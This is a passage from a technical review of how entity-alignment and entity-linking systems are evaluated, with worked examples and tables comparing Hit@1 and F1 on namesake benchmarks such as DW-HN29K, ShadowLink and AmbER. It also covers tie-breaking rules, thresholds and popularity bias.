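| HELEA | yes | 0.967 |

The published results also include accuracy, which can be calculated from precision and recall because the numbers of positives and negatives are known. The accuracies reported for ChatEA and BERT-INT on DW-HN29K do not match their reported precision and recall, so F1 is the safer basis for comparison.

The name-only encoder beats exact name comparison by 0.08, but only because it accepts nearly everything. Jang and colleagues report typical similarities of about 0.9999 for same-name negatives and 0.9608 for true matches. They give these figures when discussing HELEA's encoder, but they look more like the scores of an encoder that reads only names, which always gives identical strings identical vectors. With these scores, any threshold high enough to reject the same-name negatives also rejects the true matches, so the best F1 comes from a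 threshold that accepts both.

BERT-INT's result is more surprising, since it had the highest Hit@1 on DW-15K. *BERT-INT* (2020) describes a matcher that feeds an entity's description to BERT and uses the name only if there is no description. It then compares the two entities' neighbours one by one, using the same kind of text. Jang and colleagues believe that name similarity dominates the resulting score, so that namesakes end up with almost the same representation. That explanation can't be complete for a matcher that uses names only when descriptions are missing, and BERT-INT still ranks most true matches above their namesakes. But no single threshold on its scores separates the two groups, and the one it used gave roughly the same F1 as labelling every pair a match.

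UniEA's F1 is low too, but names cannot be the reason. The model, presented in *Unifying Dual-Space Embedding for Entity Alignment via Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), starts from a random vector for every entity and learns only from the links in the graphs, so it has no access to names. It may instead have trouble with the new nodes. *BERT-INT* points out that graph networks have to see the test entities during training, and many of the namesakes probably come from outside the old 15,000-entity samples. A low score on a same-name test therefore does not prove that a matcher relies on names. Proving that also requires a high score against random negatives and some evidence that the matcher reads names.

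SelfKG does use names. It starts from pretrained text vectors, mixes in those of one-hop neighbours, and uses no labelled pairs. Like UniEA, it scored below ChatEA on both tests.

The systems with large language models did better, and the ranking from the old test changed. *HLMEA* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses small language models to pick candidates and a large one to refine the choice, then trains the small ones on the large one's output. HLMEA had a lower Hit@1 than the name-only encoder on DW-15K, but its F1 on DW-HN29K is about 0.19 higher. Choosing between the two by their scores on the old test would have meant rejecting HLMEA, which is much better at keeping namesakes apart.

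ChatEA, from *Unlocking the Power of Large Language Models for Entity Alignment* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to HELEA. It rewrites an entity's facts as a small piece of Python code and has a language model add a description from its background knowledge. The model then scores the name, links, dates and description in turn. If no candidate is convincing, it looks at a longer list. ChatEA had no special training on namesakes and still scored 0.915 on DW-HN29K and 0.920 on DY-HN27K, where HELEA scored 0.931.

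A difference of 0.011 is too small to rank HELEA and ChatEA on DY-HN27K. When Jang and colleagues replaced Gemma with another open model, GPT-oss-120B, and changed nothing else, HELEA's F1 fell to about 0.89 on DY-HN27K, below ChatEA's, and to 0.940 on DW-HN29K, still above ChatEA's. However, ChatEA needs far more computation per query.

These tests compare whole systems with very unequal resources. Under the usual split of DW-15K, which Wang and colleagues follow, UniEA learns from 3,000 matched pairs. HELEA's encoder learned from more than five million pairs, built by the same procedure as the test, and its language model has 31 billion parameters. The results show that reading the facts around an entity with a large language model works well against namesakes. They are weaker evidence about which design would be best with equal data and computing power.

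### Does training on namesakes help?

The same grouping of names also produced two training sets, from which a script removed any overlap with the tests. DW-Train has 5.57 million pairs, including 3.09 million negatives, and DY-Train has 2.00 million, including 0.54 million negatives. Most of the mined negatives pair two nodes from the same graph, such as two Wikidata items with the same name. Wikidata supplied 2.22 million of these, while only 2,701 mined negatives pair a DBpedia node with a Wikidata node.

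To test whether hard negatives or just more data improves performance, Jang and colleagues trained HELEA's encoder on two sets of 1.1 million pairs. With only positives, its F1 on DW-HN29K was 0.849. With a random fifth of DW-Train, which mixes positives and same-name negatives, it was 0.877. Training on all of DW-Train gave 0.876, so more data of the same kind did not help. They conclude that the gain comes from the hard negatives.

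The experiment supports that conclusion about the gain, but the gain is small. Training with hard negatives improved the encoder by 0.028, and Jang and colleagues describe as marginal an improvement of less than 0.03 for BERT-INT from the same kind of training. The encoder that never saw a hard negative in training was already 0.19 above the always-yes baseline, so most of its success must come from reading the triples.

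The encoder trained on all of DW-Train has an F1 of 0.876 in this experiment but 0.853 in the main comparison, and the difference is unexplained. A different threshold could account for it. The gap is almost as large as the effect of the hard negatives, so without repeated runs it's hard to say how reliable that effect is.

Training on namesakes kept Hit@1 on the old test stable for every amount of data. It might help more with a training objective designed for hard negatives and training batches that contain namesakes, both of which Jang and colleagues suggest as future work.

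### Hiding the names

Jang and colleagues' code repository has results from a more direct test of what names contribute. They trained and ran HELEA again without the entity's own name, leaving only its triples, which still included the names of its neighbours.

| System | Names | Hit@1, DW-15K | F1, DW-HN29K | Hit@1, DY-15K | F1, DY-HN27K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | shown | 0.987 | 0.853 | 0.989 | 0.638 |
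| Encoder alone | hidden | 0.814 | 0.894 | 0.220 | 0.737 |
| HELEA | shown | 0.993 | 0.967 | 0.992 | 0.932 |
| HELEA | hidden | 0.875 | 0.972 | 0.271 | 0.905 |

On the DBpedia–Wikidata tests, hiding the names raised the encoder's F1 by 0.041 but lowered its Hit@1 by 0.173, increasing misses from about 140 to about 1,950 out of 10,500 test queries. The name helps greatly in finding one entity among thousands because it rules out nearly all of them. But when the encoder only has to decide whether two entities with the same name are the same thing, the name pulls the scores of matches and non-matches together and makes the encoder worse.

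With the language model added, the yes/no result is about the same with names (0.967) as without them (0.972). This is the best evidence that HELEA's high F1 on DW-HN29K does not depend on names. It also makes it less likely that the language model is just recognising famous entities by name and recalling facts about them from its training, though it could still identify an entity from a distinctive set of facts.

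The DBpedia–YAGO results show that the data contains little besides names to identify an entity. Without names, the encoder ranks the right match first for only 22% of queries, while comparing names gets 99.9% on the same test. YAGO has on average 8.79 triples per entity, against 28.53 for Wikidata, and many entities probably have nearly the same few facts as others. A matcher can therefore score perfectly on DY-15K and still fail to identify most of its entities from their facts, which only the run without names shows.

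Hiding the names also lowers the full system's F1 on DY-HN27K, from 0.932 to 0.905, even though every pair in that test has identical names, so the name can't distinguish a match from a non-match. An encoder that works without names often leaves the true match off the list of ten candidates, which may lower the score by giving the language model worse alternatives to compare a candidate with. A name may also help the language model make sense of a handful of facts.

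The repository gives an F1 of 0.638 for the encoder alone on DY-HN27K with names shown, but the paper gives 0.719. If the repository's figure is right, the encoder is hardly better than accepting every pair, which gets 0.628, and hiding the names raises its F1 by 0.099. If the paper's figure is right, the encoder has learned something useful from the triples, and hiding the names adds only 0.018.

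## Why one matcher can have a high Hit@1 and a low F1

Jang and colleagues report that BERT-INT ranks the true match first (Hit@1) for 93.4% of DBpedia–Wikidata queries, even with namesakes in the candidate pool, but that its F1 on the yes/no pairs of DW-HN29K is 0.688. Accepting every pair would give an F1 of 0.662, which is barely lower. Both results are possible because Hit@1 depends only on how the candidates for one query compare with one another, whereas F1 depends on a single threshold for the pairs of all queries.

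### Three queries and one threshold

Suppose a matcher handles three queries, each with two candidates, the true match and a namesake. The scores are made up.

| Query | True match | Namesake |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The true match scores highest in every row, so Hit@1 is 1. A yes/no test applies one threshold to all six scores, and the namesake for query A scores higher than the true matches for B and C. Any threshold that accepts those two matches therefore also accepts that namesake.

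| Lowest accepted score | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.59 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 |

The best possible F1 is 0.75. With n queries of this kind, a threshold that accepts k true matches also accepts k − 1 namesakes, so

F1 = 2k / (2k + (k − 1) + (n − k)) = 2k / (2k + n − 1)

F1 increases with k, the number of true matches accepted, so the best threshold accepts all n of them and gives an F1 of 2n/(3n − 1). This is 0.69 for ten queries and tends to 0.67 as n grows, which is the F1 of answering yes to every pair in a balanced test. A matcher with a perfect Hit@1 can therefore have an F1 barely better than that of always answering yes. AUROC also pools the queries, and here it is (n + 1)/(2n), which tends to 0.5.

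The small gap between match and namesake lowers F1 only when the general level of the scores varies from query to query by more than that gap. If the scores were 0.90 and 0.89 for all three queries, a threshold of 0.895 would separate them perfectly. A matcher that compares text could easily produce such variation. A famous play with a long description in both graphs may score high against anything similar, while a village with three recorded facts may score low even against its true match.

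### BERT-INT among the namesakes

Jang and colleagues ran their ranking test with namesakes on pools with one candidate for every row of the benchmark, 29,718 for DW-HN29K and 27,635 for DY-HN27K. Every query has at least one wrong candidate with the same name. They left out ChatEA, which would need separate language model calls for each candidate.

| Matcher | Hit@1, DW-HN29K | F1, DW-HN29K | Hit@1, DY-HN27K | F1, DY-HN27K |
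|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-INT | 0.934 | 0.688 | 0.897 | 0.717 |
| SelfKG | 0.897 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.709 |
| HLMEA | 0.669 | 0.858 | 0.872 | 0.705 |
| HELEA's encoder alone | 0.949 | 0.853 | 0.889 | 0.719 |
| HELEA | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.923 | 0.931 |

The explanation that BERT-INT gives true matches and namesakes nearly identical scores is incomplete. A single threshold could still separate the two groups, as in the example with 0.90 and 0.89, unless score levels also vary between queries.

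The published figures suggest that the scores of a true match and its namesake rise and fall together from query to query, as they do in the example. BERT-INT's precision of 0.557 and recall of 0.901 imply that it accepted 90% of the true matches and about 70% of the negatives. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, their averages are about three quarters of a standard deviation apart, and a randomly chosen true match would outscore a randomly chosen negative about 70% of the time. Yet a true match outscores its own namesake at least 93% of the time, since it has to beat every candidate in the pool to rank first. If the two scores within a query varied independently, these two rates would be about the same. This estimate assumes that both results come from the same version of BERT-INT, which Jang and colleagues trained further on same-name negatives for the yes/no test.

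Two plots would show whether this explanation is right. One would show the scores of all true matches and all negatives, which should overlap heavily. The other would show, for each query, the true match's score minus the namesake's. Nearly all of these differences should be positive but small compared with the spread of scores in the first plot. The average similarities that Jang and colleagues publish can't replace these plots, because averages don't show which candidate scores highest within a query.

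On DY-HN27K, HELEA's encoder is a cleaner example than BERT-INT of a matcher with a high Hit@1 and a low F1, because both results come from the same similarity score. SelfKG is a less clean example, because its F1 comes from a separate classifier that Jang and colleagues trained on its vectors.

### HLMEA, where F1 is the higher score

On DW-HN29K, HLMEA accepted 90% of true matches, the same share as BERT-INT, but only about 20% of the negatives. Its F1 is therefore much higher than BERT-INT's, at 0.858, although its Hit@1 of 0.669 is the lowest in the table.

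A large pool can produce this combination. Suppose each of N wrong candidates has the same small chance ε of outscoring the true match, independently of the others. Then

Hit@1 = (1 − ε)^N

With 29,717 wrong candidates, Hit@1 falls to 0.669 if ε is about 1 in 74,000. Errors that rare would hardly affect F1 on a test with 15,000 negatives. On the old test, with 10,500 candidates, HLMEA had a Hit@1 of 0.842. By the same formula, enlarging that pool to 29,718 would lower Hit@1 to 0.61, even if none of the new candidates were namesakes. The formula overstates the effect because errors cluster in hard queries, but the size of the pool could explain most of the fall in HLMEA's Hit@1.

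A candidate stage that loses true matches has a similar effect. If HLMEA's small language models drop the true match from the shortlist, its large model can't rank that match first. For example, if the shortlist kept the true match for 72% of queries and the large model chose correctly in 93% of those cases, Hit@1 would be 0.67. A yes/no test supplies the pair, so a system that scores it directly can't lose it this way. HLMEA had some trouble of this kind even in the smaller pool of DW-15K, where the true match was among its first ten candidates for 93.1% of queries, compared with 99.5% for HELEA.

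Jang and colleagues cite HLMEA's fall in Hit@1 as evidence that "name-reliant methods suffer the most", but elsewhere in the paper they count it among the structure-aware methods because of its F1. The second description fits its results on DW-HN29K better, since it rejected four fifths of the namesakes, which a matcher that relied on names could not do. On DY-HN27K, whose graphs contain fewer facts, HLMEA has the usual high Hit@1 and low F1.

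### What a name lookup would score in the same pool

Jang and colleagues report no name-only Hit@1 for these pools, so a reader cannot tell how much of a score of 0.9 comes from names. The result for exact name comparison can be calculated from the name overlap rates, but only after the evaluator chooses a rule for ties.

If the true match has the query's name and so do m wrong candidates, they all tie, and random tie-breaking puts the true match first with probability 1/(m + 1). If the true match has a different name, a namesake beats it. With a as the name overlap rate among positives, the expected result is

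Hit@1 = a / (m + 1)

The table assumes exactly one namesake per query. More of them would lower the figures for random ties.

| Rule for ties | DW-HN29K | DY-HN27K |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Realistic | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 0 |

The realistic rule gives a Hit@1 of zero because the mean of ranks 1 and 2 is 1.5, which does not count as first place. Its MRR is more informative because each tied query scores 0.67.

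HLMEA's 0.669 on DW-HN29K is well above the score of a name lookup that breaks ties at random and well below that of one that breaks them optimistically. On DY-HN27K, a name lookup with optimistic tie-breaking would beat every system in the table, including HELEA, even though names carry no information there. Any Hit@1 reported on such a pool therefore has to come with its tie rule.

Researchers who predict missing facts in knowledge graphs have run into this problem. *MLMLM* (2020) notes that the field's usual evaluation protocol placed the correct answer first among ties, so a model that scored every candidate zero would get a perfect result. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2019) traces the odd results of several neural models to this rule and recommends breaking ties at random.

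Berrendorf and colleagues classified the code behind 27 works on fact prediction and entity alignment. Eight used the optimistic rule, three the realistic and two the pessimistic. The other fourteen left the order of tied candidates to a sorting routine. If such a program lists the true matches before the added negatives, a sort that keeps ties in their original order gives the optimistic result even if nobody chose that rule.

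### Thresholds and the share of positives

F1 also depends on a hidden setting, the data on which the evaluator chose the threshold. Let A be the number of accepted pairs and P the number of positives, so F1 = 2TP/(A + P). Lowering the threshold slightly adds a small group of pairs, of which a share π are true matches. On average, each new pair adds 2π to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if π is greater than half the current F1.

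By this rule, HELEA's F1 of 0.949 on the held-out DBpedia–YAGO pairs means that a borderline pair at the best threshold has about a 47% chance of being a match. The held-out pairs are 73% positive, while DY-HN27K is 46% positive. If the score distributions for matches and non-matches stay the same in DY-HN27K, the odds of a match at that threshold fall by a factor of about three. The chance drops to 22%, so most of the borderline pairs the threshold accepts are wrong.

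HELEA seems to lose little from its choice of threshold. A threshold that was much too low would push recall well above precision, but the two are close on DY-HN27K, at 0.938 and 0.925. Few of its pairs score near the threshold. A matcher whose scores for matches and non-matches overlap heavily has many more pairs there, so a bad threshold would hurt it more.

F1 also changes with the share of positives, even if the matcher behaves the same way. On DY-HN27K, HELEA's encoder has a precision of 0.670 and a recall of 0.776. It accepts 78% of true matches and 32% of negatives. If it kept those two rates on a set with 73% positives, as in the held-out pairs, its precision would be 0.87 and its F1 would rise from 0.72 to 0.82. Its actual F1 on the held-out pairs is 0.90, so about half of the difference between the two sets comes from the mix of positives and negatives. Hit@1 doesn't depend on this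 mix because it uses only queries that have a match.

### When a query may have no match

Berrendorf and colleagues point out that a ranking score suits a search where a match is known to exist or where a person will check the suggestions. A cataloguer who looks at the first few candidates for *Romeo and Juliet* doesn't mind if the scores for another title are generally higher or lower. A program that merges records without supervision has to be able to return "no match", so precision and F1 are the relevant scores for it.

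Such a program could avoid thresholds by accepting the best candidate for each query, but it would then accept a wrong candidate whenever a query has no true match. In the example with queries A, B and C, this rule gives a perfect F1. Now add a query D that has no true match, only a namesake with a score of 0.85. The rule accepts the namesake, and any threshold that rejects the namesake also rejects the true matches at 0.80 and 0.60. If half of all queries are like D, the rule's F1 is 0.67.

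In entity alignment, entities without a counterpart are called dangling. In *Knowing the No-match*, Sun, Chen and Hu (2021) built a benchmark for them, DBP2.0, from the Chinese, Japanese, French and English versions of DBpedia. The links between language versions are incomplete, so a missing link does not prove that an entity has no counterpart. The researchers therefore began with two graphs in which every entity had a known match and deleted different entities from each. In the Chinese–English pair, this left 61% of the Chinese entities and 72% of the English ones without a match.

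They evaluated matchers in two ways. The first used only queries with a match and reported Hit@1. The second used all queries, let the matcher reject some, and counted every link from a dangling entity as an error. It reported precision, recall and F1, and they called Hit@1 and MRR "not applicable" there.

Their best method for Chinese–English adds a dangling-entity detector to MTransE, an early matcher that learns from links alone. Training pushes known dangling entities away from randomly chosen entities in the other graph. The detector then rejects a query if the distance to its nearest candidate is greater than the average for the target graph, a threshold that is the same for all queries.

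| Direction | Hit@1, queries with a match | Precision, all queries | Recall, all queries | F1, all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.360 | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.335 |
| English to Chinese | 0.357 | 0.241 | 0.376 | 0.294 |

MTransE's Hit@1 is nearly the same in both directions, but its precision is much lower from English to Chinese. The published rates imply that about 37% of the links it proposes from Chinese to English, and about half of those from English to Chinese, start from an entity with no counterpart. Hit@1 doesn't reflect this difference because its test excludes those entities. MTransE doesn't read names, so the two kinds of score can differ without a name shortcut.

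Sun and colleagues also plot the similarity between each query and its nearest candidate, a plot that is missing for BERT-INT. The similarity averages 0.80 for entities with a match and 0.62 for dangling ones, but the two distributions overlap, and many dangling entities have a very close neighbour.

Matchers with similar F1 scores can also differ in precision and recall. *Lambda* (Yin, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a matcher that needs no labelled dangling entities. From Chinese to English, its F1 is 0.344, close to the older method's 0.335, but its precision is lower (0.279) and its recall is higher (0.447). It finds more of the true matches by proposing nearly 40% more links, but over 70% of its links are wrong. The older method is better for avoiding false merges, despite its lower F1.

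To compare their matcher with systems that never reject a query, Yin and colleagues had to switch to a dataset in which only the target graph has dangling entities. Every query in that dataset has a match, so Hit@1 applies again.

The same distinction matters for predicting missing facts. Wang, Ruffinelli and colleagues (2018) argue in *On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion* that the usual ranking test includes only questions that are known to have an answer. One of their examples is a model that gives the same score to a fact and its reverse. If it learns that Herbert Simon was nominated for the Nobel Prize, it gives an equally high score to the claim that the Nobel Prize was nominated for Herbert Simon. The ranking test doesn't include the question of who or what the Nobel Prize was nominated for, so the error doesn't lower the model's result. Their alternative ranks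 all possible pairs for a relation in one list, so high-scoring false facts push true ones down.

### Both kinds of score on medical vocabularies

*Machine Learning-Friendly Biomedical Datasets for Equivalence and Subsumption Ontology Matching* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports both Hit@1 and F1 for the same systems. Its benchmark, Bio-ML, tests how well systems find concepts that are the same in two medical vocabularies, such as two lists of diseases. In the ranking test, which gives Hit@1, each query has the true match and 100 wrong candidates. The sampler aims to choose half of the wrong candidates because their labels share distinctive pieces of words with the true match, and half because they are close to it in the vocabulary's hierarchy. The matching test compares a system's final list of links with the reference list and gives precision, recall and F1.

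EditSim, the simplest system, is a name matcher that compares the spelling of labels. BERTMap trains a language model to recognise synonyms, and LogMap combines label matching with logical checks.

| Vocabularies | System | Hit@1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCIT and DOID, diseases | EditSim | 0.884 | 0.838 |
| NCIT and DOID, diseases | LogMap | 0.364 | 0.773 |
| NCIT and DOID, diseases | BERTMap | 0.953 | 0.868 |
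| SNOMED CT and NCIT, tumours | EditSim | 0.876 | 0.759 |
| SNOMED CT and NCIT, tumours | LogMap | 0.747 | 0.657 |
| SNOMED CT and NCIT, tumours | BERTMap | 0.939 | 0.711 |

BERTMap has a higher Hit@1 than EditSim on all five pairs of vocabularies in the benchmark but a lower F1 on two of them. On the tumour vocabularies, its precision is 0.655, compared with 0.815 for EditSim. When BERTMap was also trained on a fifth of the known links, its Hit@1 on these vocabularies rose to 0.947 while its F1 fell to 0.664. Part of that fall comes from a smaller test set, which also lowered EditSim's F1 from 0.759 to 0.743.

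He and colleagues suggest that EditSim did well on tumours because these vocabularies have little hierarchy to exploit. That doesn't explain why BERTMap ranked candidates better. A threshold that accepts too many links would explain both results. So would an incomplete reference list, because correct links missing from the list count as errors. He and colleagues warn that incomplete lists penalise systems with high recall.

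LogMap has the opposite pattern on the disease vocabularies, with a respectable F1 and a very low Hit@1. After scoring single pairs, it takes several more steps to produce its final list, including removing links that contradict each other. The ranking test measures only the scoring, so He and colleagues use the two tests to locate faults. If a system ranks well but matches badly, they advise its developers to check the steps that search for and filter links.

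*DeepOnto* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a practical use of BERTMap in which many queries had no match. Samsung's British research laboratory wanted to link 984 health topics from the National Health Service website to the disease vocabulary DOID, and three medical experts judged the links. Raising the threshold from 0.995 to 0.999 increased precision from 0.805 to 0.922 but lowered recall from 0.883 to 0.820. Many of the topics were treatments or symptoms, which have no correct entry in a list of diseases. One false link connected the drug aspirin to aspirin-induced respiratory disease. At the lower threshold, leaving out the treatments and symptoms increased precision from 0.805 to 0.837 without changing recall.

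## Finding the right entity when a better-known one has the same name

Every item in the alignment tests has a record of facts, but programs that read text often have much less information, perhaps one name in one sentence. Entity linking is the task of finding the knowledge-base entry that such a mention refers to. Document retrieval poses a similar problem when a query contains a name, because the program has to rank documents about the right entity with that name above the rest.

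"Abe Lincoln" may mean the US president or a trombonist. In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) gave BLINK, an entity linker from 2020, the question "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" It ranked the president's Wikipedia article first and the musician's sixth. Comparing names doesn't help here, since both men have the same name. BLINK's answer seems to come from another shortcut, choosing the most popular person with that name.

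### Popularity on ordinary tests

Most linking tests are samples of news articles, tweets or web pages, so entities appear in them in proportion to how often people write about them. A linker that ignores the text and always picks a name's best-known bearer is right for whatever share of the mentions refer to that bearer. If 98 in 100 mentions of "Abe Lincoln" mean the president, it scores 0.98 on that name but is wrong every time about the musician of the same name. On a test with one query for each of k bearers, it would score 1/k.

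*LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) lists results for choosing the most frequent entity on ZELDA, a collection of nine linking tests. This rule is right for 63.5% of mentions in AIDA, a standard test built from news articles, and for 83.4% in a set of Reddit posts. LUKE, a trained neural linker, gets 81.5% on the same posts, slightly less than the rule, which ignores the text around each mention.

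An entity's popularity is evidence, just as its name is. If 98 of every 100 mentions of a name refer to the president and 2 to the musician, the odds against the musician are 49 to 1 before the linker reads the sentence. The linker should choose the musician only if the sentence's wording is more than 49 times as likely in a mention of him as in a mention of the president. A question about playing an instrument should easily exceed that ratio, but a linker that takes the shortcut uses only the 49 to 1 odds and ignores the sentence.

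### AmbER sets

Chen and colleagues built AmbER sets (short for Ambiguous Entity Retrieval) to test for this. Each set is a group of Wikidata entities that share a name, with queries about them. The team collected every alias in Wikidata and kept those that belong to more than one entity. The head of a set is the entity whose Wikipedia article had the most page views in October 2019, and the others are the tail. The team dropped any set in which the head led the next entity by less than 10%.

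Each query had to have one right answer, so the builders used facts such as a person's instrument, sports team or battles, and discarded any type of fact that applied to more than one entity in a set. They could ask which battle Abe Lincoln fought in, because only one Abe Lincoln fought in a war, but not where he was born. They also required the answer to appear near the start of the entity's article, which removed about two thirds of the facts about people.

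This left 2,093 sets of people and 5,237 sets of other things, such as Apple the company and Apple the band. Templates turned each fact into four queries: a question, a short phrase made of the name and the property, a true claim to check, and a false one. There are about 79,000 queries in total.

The table gives Hit@1 for the questions. TF-IDF scores literal word overlap, and DPR compares text vectors from a neural network. BLINK and Bootleg are entity linkers that rank the articles of the entities they find. The last column gives a stricter score, the share of sets in which the system got every question right.

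| Sets | Retriever | Head | Tail | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | TF-IDF | 0.282 | 0.073 | 0.001 |
| People | DPR | 0.196 | 0.079 | 0.011 |
| People | BLINK | 0.405 | 0.246 | 0.066 |
| People | Bootleg | 0.771 | 0.591 | 0.361 |
| Other things | TF-IDF | 0.217 | 0.054 | 0.003 |
| Other things | DPR | 0.492 | 0.222 | 0.093 |
| Other things | BLINK | 0.447 | 0.249 | 0.101 |
| Other things | Bootleg | 0.695 | 0.493 | 0.290 |

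Every retriever did worse on tail entities, and the difference grew with the gap in page views. TF-IDF does not measure popularity directly, but Chen and colleagues suggest that popular entities have longer articles, which may raise their word counts.

The strict score is useful because a retriever that always returned the head entity's article would get zero. Low scores need careful interpretation, though. A set of people has 2.84 questions on average, and Bootleg answers 67.2% of them correctly. If its errors were random, it would get about 0.672^2.84, or 32%, of the sets entirely right, which is close to the actual 36%. Most of the drop from 67% to 36% therefore comes from requiring several right answers at once.

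Chen and colleagues also counted how often a namesake's article ranked above the right one, which is more direct evidence of confusion. When Bootleg handled questions about people, this happened with 28.7% of tail questions and 3.7% of head questions. Given its error rates, a namesake outranked the right article in about 70% of its tail errors but only 16% of its head errors. DPR made many more mistakes, but namesakes were involved in under a third of its tail errors.

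For some systems, a query's wording mattered as much as the entity's popularity. On the sets of other things, Bootleg's Hit@1 was 0.598 for questions but 0.035 for claims to check, although both came from the same facts.

Two checks suggest that the tail queries were answerable. In the first, seven readers saw about 120 questions, each with three articles about namesakes. They chose the right article every time for questions about people and 97.9% of the time for questions about other things. The best retriever, given the same choices, was right 79.6% and 74.1% of the time. In the second check, a language model answered the questions using the correct article. On questions about things other than people, its answers scored 85.1 out of 100 for head entities and 81.8 for tail entities. These scores fell to 31.3 and 20.4 when DPR supplied the articles, so the weakness was in finding the right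 article.

### ShadowLink

In *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021) built a similar test for entity linking, called ShadowLink. They say that a popular entity overshadows a less popular one if both have the same name. ShadowLink takes its groups of namesakes from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages and measures an entity's popularity by the number of links to its article from other articles.

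For each entity, the builders followed the references in its Wikipedia article to outside web pages and took a sentence or so that contained the entity's name. They then replaced the name with the title of the disambiguation page. For example, if Paul Smith and John Smith are in the same group, "Paul Smith" becomes "Smith". This method guarantees a correct label, but it makes some mentions vaguer than they were in the original text.

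The evaluation used four subsets. Top contains the most popular entity from each group of entities that share a name, and Shadow contains a less popular one, with 904 entities in each subset. Tail has 904 rare entities whose names are mostly unambiguous. Neutral puts each ambiguous name into sentences that give no clue to its meaning, such as a remark that something reminded the speaker of the named entity. A linker's answer to a neutral sentence shows which entity it chooses by default for that name.

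Provatorova and colleagues tested eight linkers, all of which did worse on Shadow than on Top. The table shows the four whose defaults they examined. F1 in linking tests counts mentions rather than pairs, and it equals accuracy for a linker that answers every time. The last column shows the share of wrong answers on Shadow that match the default, calculated from the published error counts.

| Linker | F1, Shadow | F1, Top | F1, Tail | Shadow errors matching the default |
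|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA (2011) | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 34% |
| WAT (2014) | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 67% |
| GENRE (2020) | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 59% |
| REL (2020) | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 65% |

GENRE and REL, the newest systems in the test, did very well on Tail, so they could link rare entities, but they failed when a rare entity had a popular namesake. AIDA, a much older linker with the same name as the news test, had the best Shadow score of all eight systems. It compares the candidates for different mentions in a text with one another.

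Provatorova and colleagues conclude that most errors on Shadow come from linkers choosing their default entity. This holds for WAT, GENRE and REL but not for AIDA, which usually chose a wrong entity other than its default. No linker scored above 0.57 even on Top, where the popular entity is the right one, so popularity explains only some of the errors.

Two people also labelled 91 of the snippets. They set aside 14 as too vague to decide and averaged 0.95 on Top and 0.96 on Shadow for the rest. Their task was easier than the linkers' because they chose between two entities, while a linker could return anything in Wikipedia. But unlike any of the linkers, they did as well with obscure entities as with famous ones.

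### NICE

A year later, in *Focusing on Context is NICE*, Provatorova, Tedeschi and colleagues (2022) tried to fix the problem by giving popularity less weight. Their method, NICE, first predicts what type of thing a mention refers to, such as a person or a place, and removes candidates of other types. The researchers trained this predictor further on two million examples in which the right answer was not the most popular candidate. NICE then scores how well each remaining candidate's description fits the text.

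The last step uses the other mentions in the text. NICE starts with the mention that has the fewest candidates and settles it by the fit score alone. It then takes the next least ambiguous mention and compares each candidate with the entities already chosen, counting two entities as related if many of the same Wikipedia articles link to both. The final score is

score = 0.7 × (relatedness to the closest chosen entity) + 0.3 × (fit with the text)

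In a sentence about Michael Jordan and machine learning, settling "machine learning" first should raise the score of the scientist over the basketball player.

The table gives F1 scores. For Shadow and Top, the researchers kept only the snippets where their candidate search had found the right entity, so the scores are higher than in the original ShadowLink results.

| Linker | Shadow | Top | AIDA news test |
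|---|---|---|---|
| REL | 0.315 | 0.705 | 0.833 |
| GENRE | 0.338 | 0.542 | 0.933 |
| Babelfy (2014) | 0.529 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| NICE | 0.583 | 0.772 | 0.804 |

NICE had the highest score of these linkers on both Shadow and Top, so attention to context did not lower its score on popular entities in short snippets. On the news test it scored 0.129 below GENRE, so someone choosing a linker by that test would have picked GENRE, which was right about overshadowed entities only a third of the time. The researchers attribute NICE's news result partly to the retrained type predictor and partly to giving NICE fewer mentions on that test. They had also tuned its settings on 200 ShadowLink examples. NICE still scored 0.189 lower on Shadow than on Top, so it reduced the effect of popularity without removing it.

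### Retrievers and language models in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems do far better on ShadowLink, which is now part of ZELDA. Rücker and Akbik (2025) describe one, VERBALIZED, in *Evaluating Design Decisions for Dual Encoder-based Entity Disambiguation*. It turns a mention and its surrounding text into one vector and each entity's description into another, then picks the nearest entity. LELA, by Haffoudhi and colleagues, uses a language model to reason about a short list of candidates, with no training on linking data. *Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of finding 16 candidates for a language model to choose from.

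| System | Shadow | Top | AIDA news test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent entity | 0.149 | 0.413 | 0.635 |
| GENRE, trained on ZELDA | 0.373 | 0.528 | 0.786 |
| LELA with Qwen3-30B | 0.488 | 0.670 | 0.842 |
| VERBALIZED | 0.663 | 0.659 | 0.882 |
| Wikipedia search, then GPT-5.4-mini | 0.597 | 0.796 | 0.854 |
| BM25 word search, then GPT-5.4-mini | 0.748 | 0.868 | 0.891 |
| VERBALIZED, then GPT-5.4-mini | 0.838 | 0.848 | 0.923 |

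The first three rows depend on ZELDA's own list of candidates for each name, which lacks the right entity for 43% of Shadow mentions and 27% of Top mentions. LELA can therefore score at most 0.567 on Shadow, however good its language model is. The missing entities also help explain why popularity scores only 0.413 on Top.

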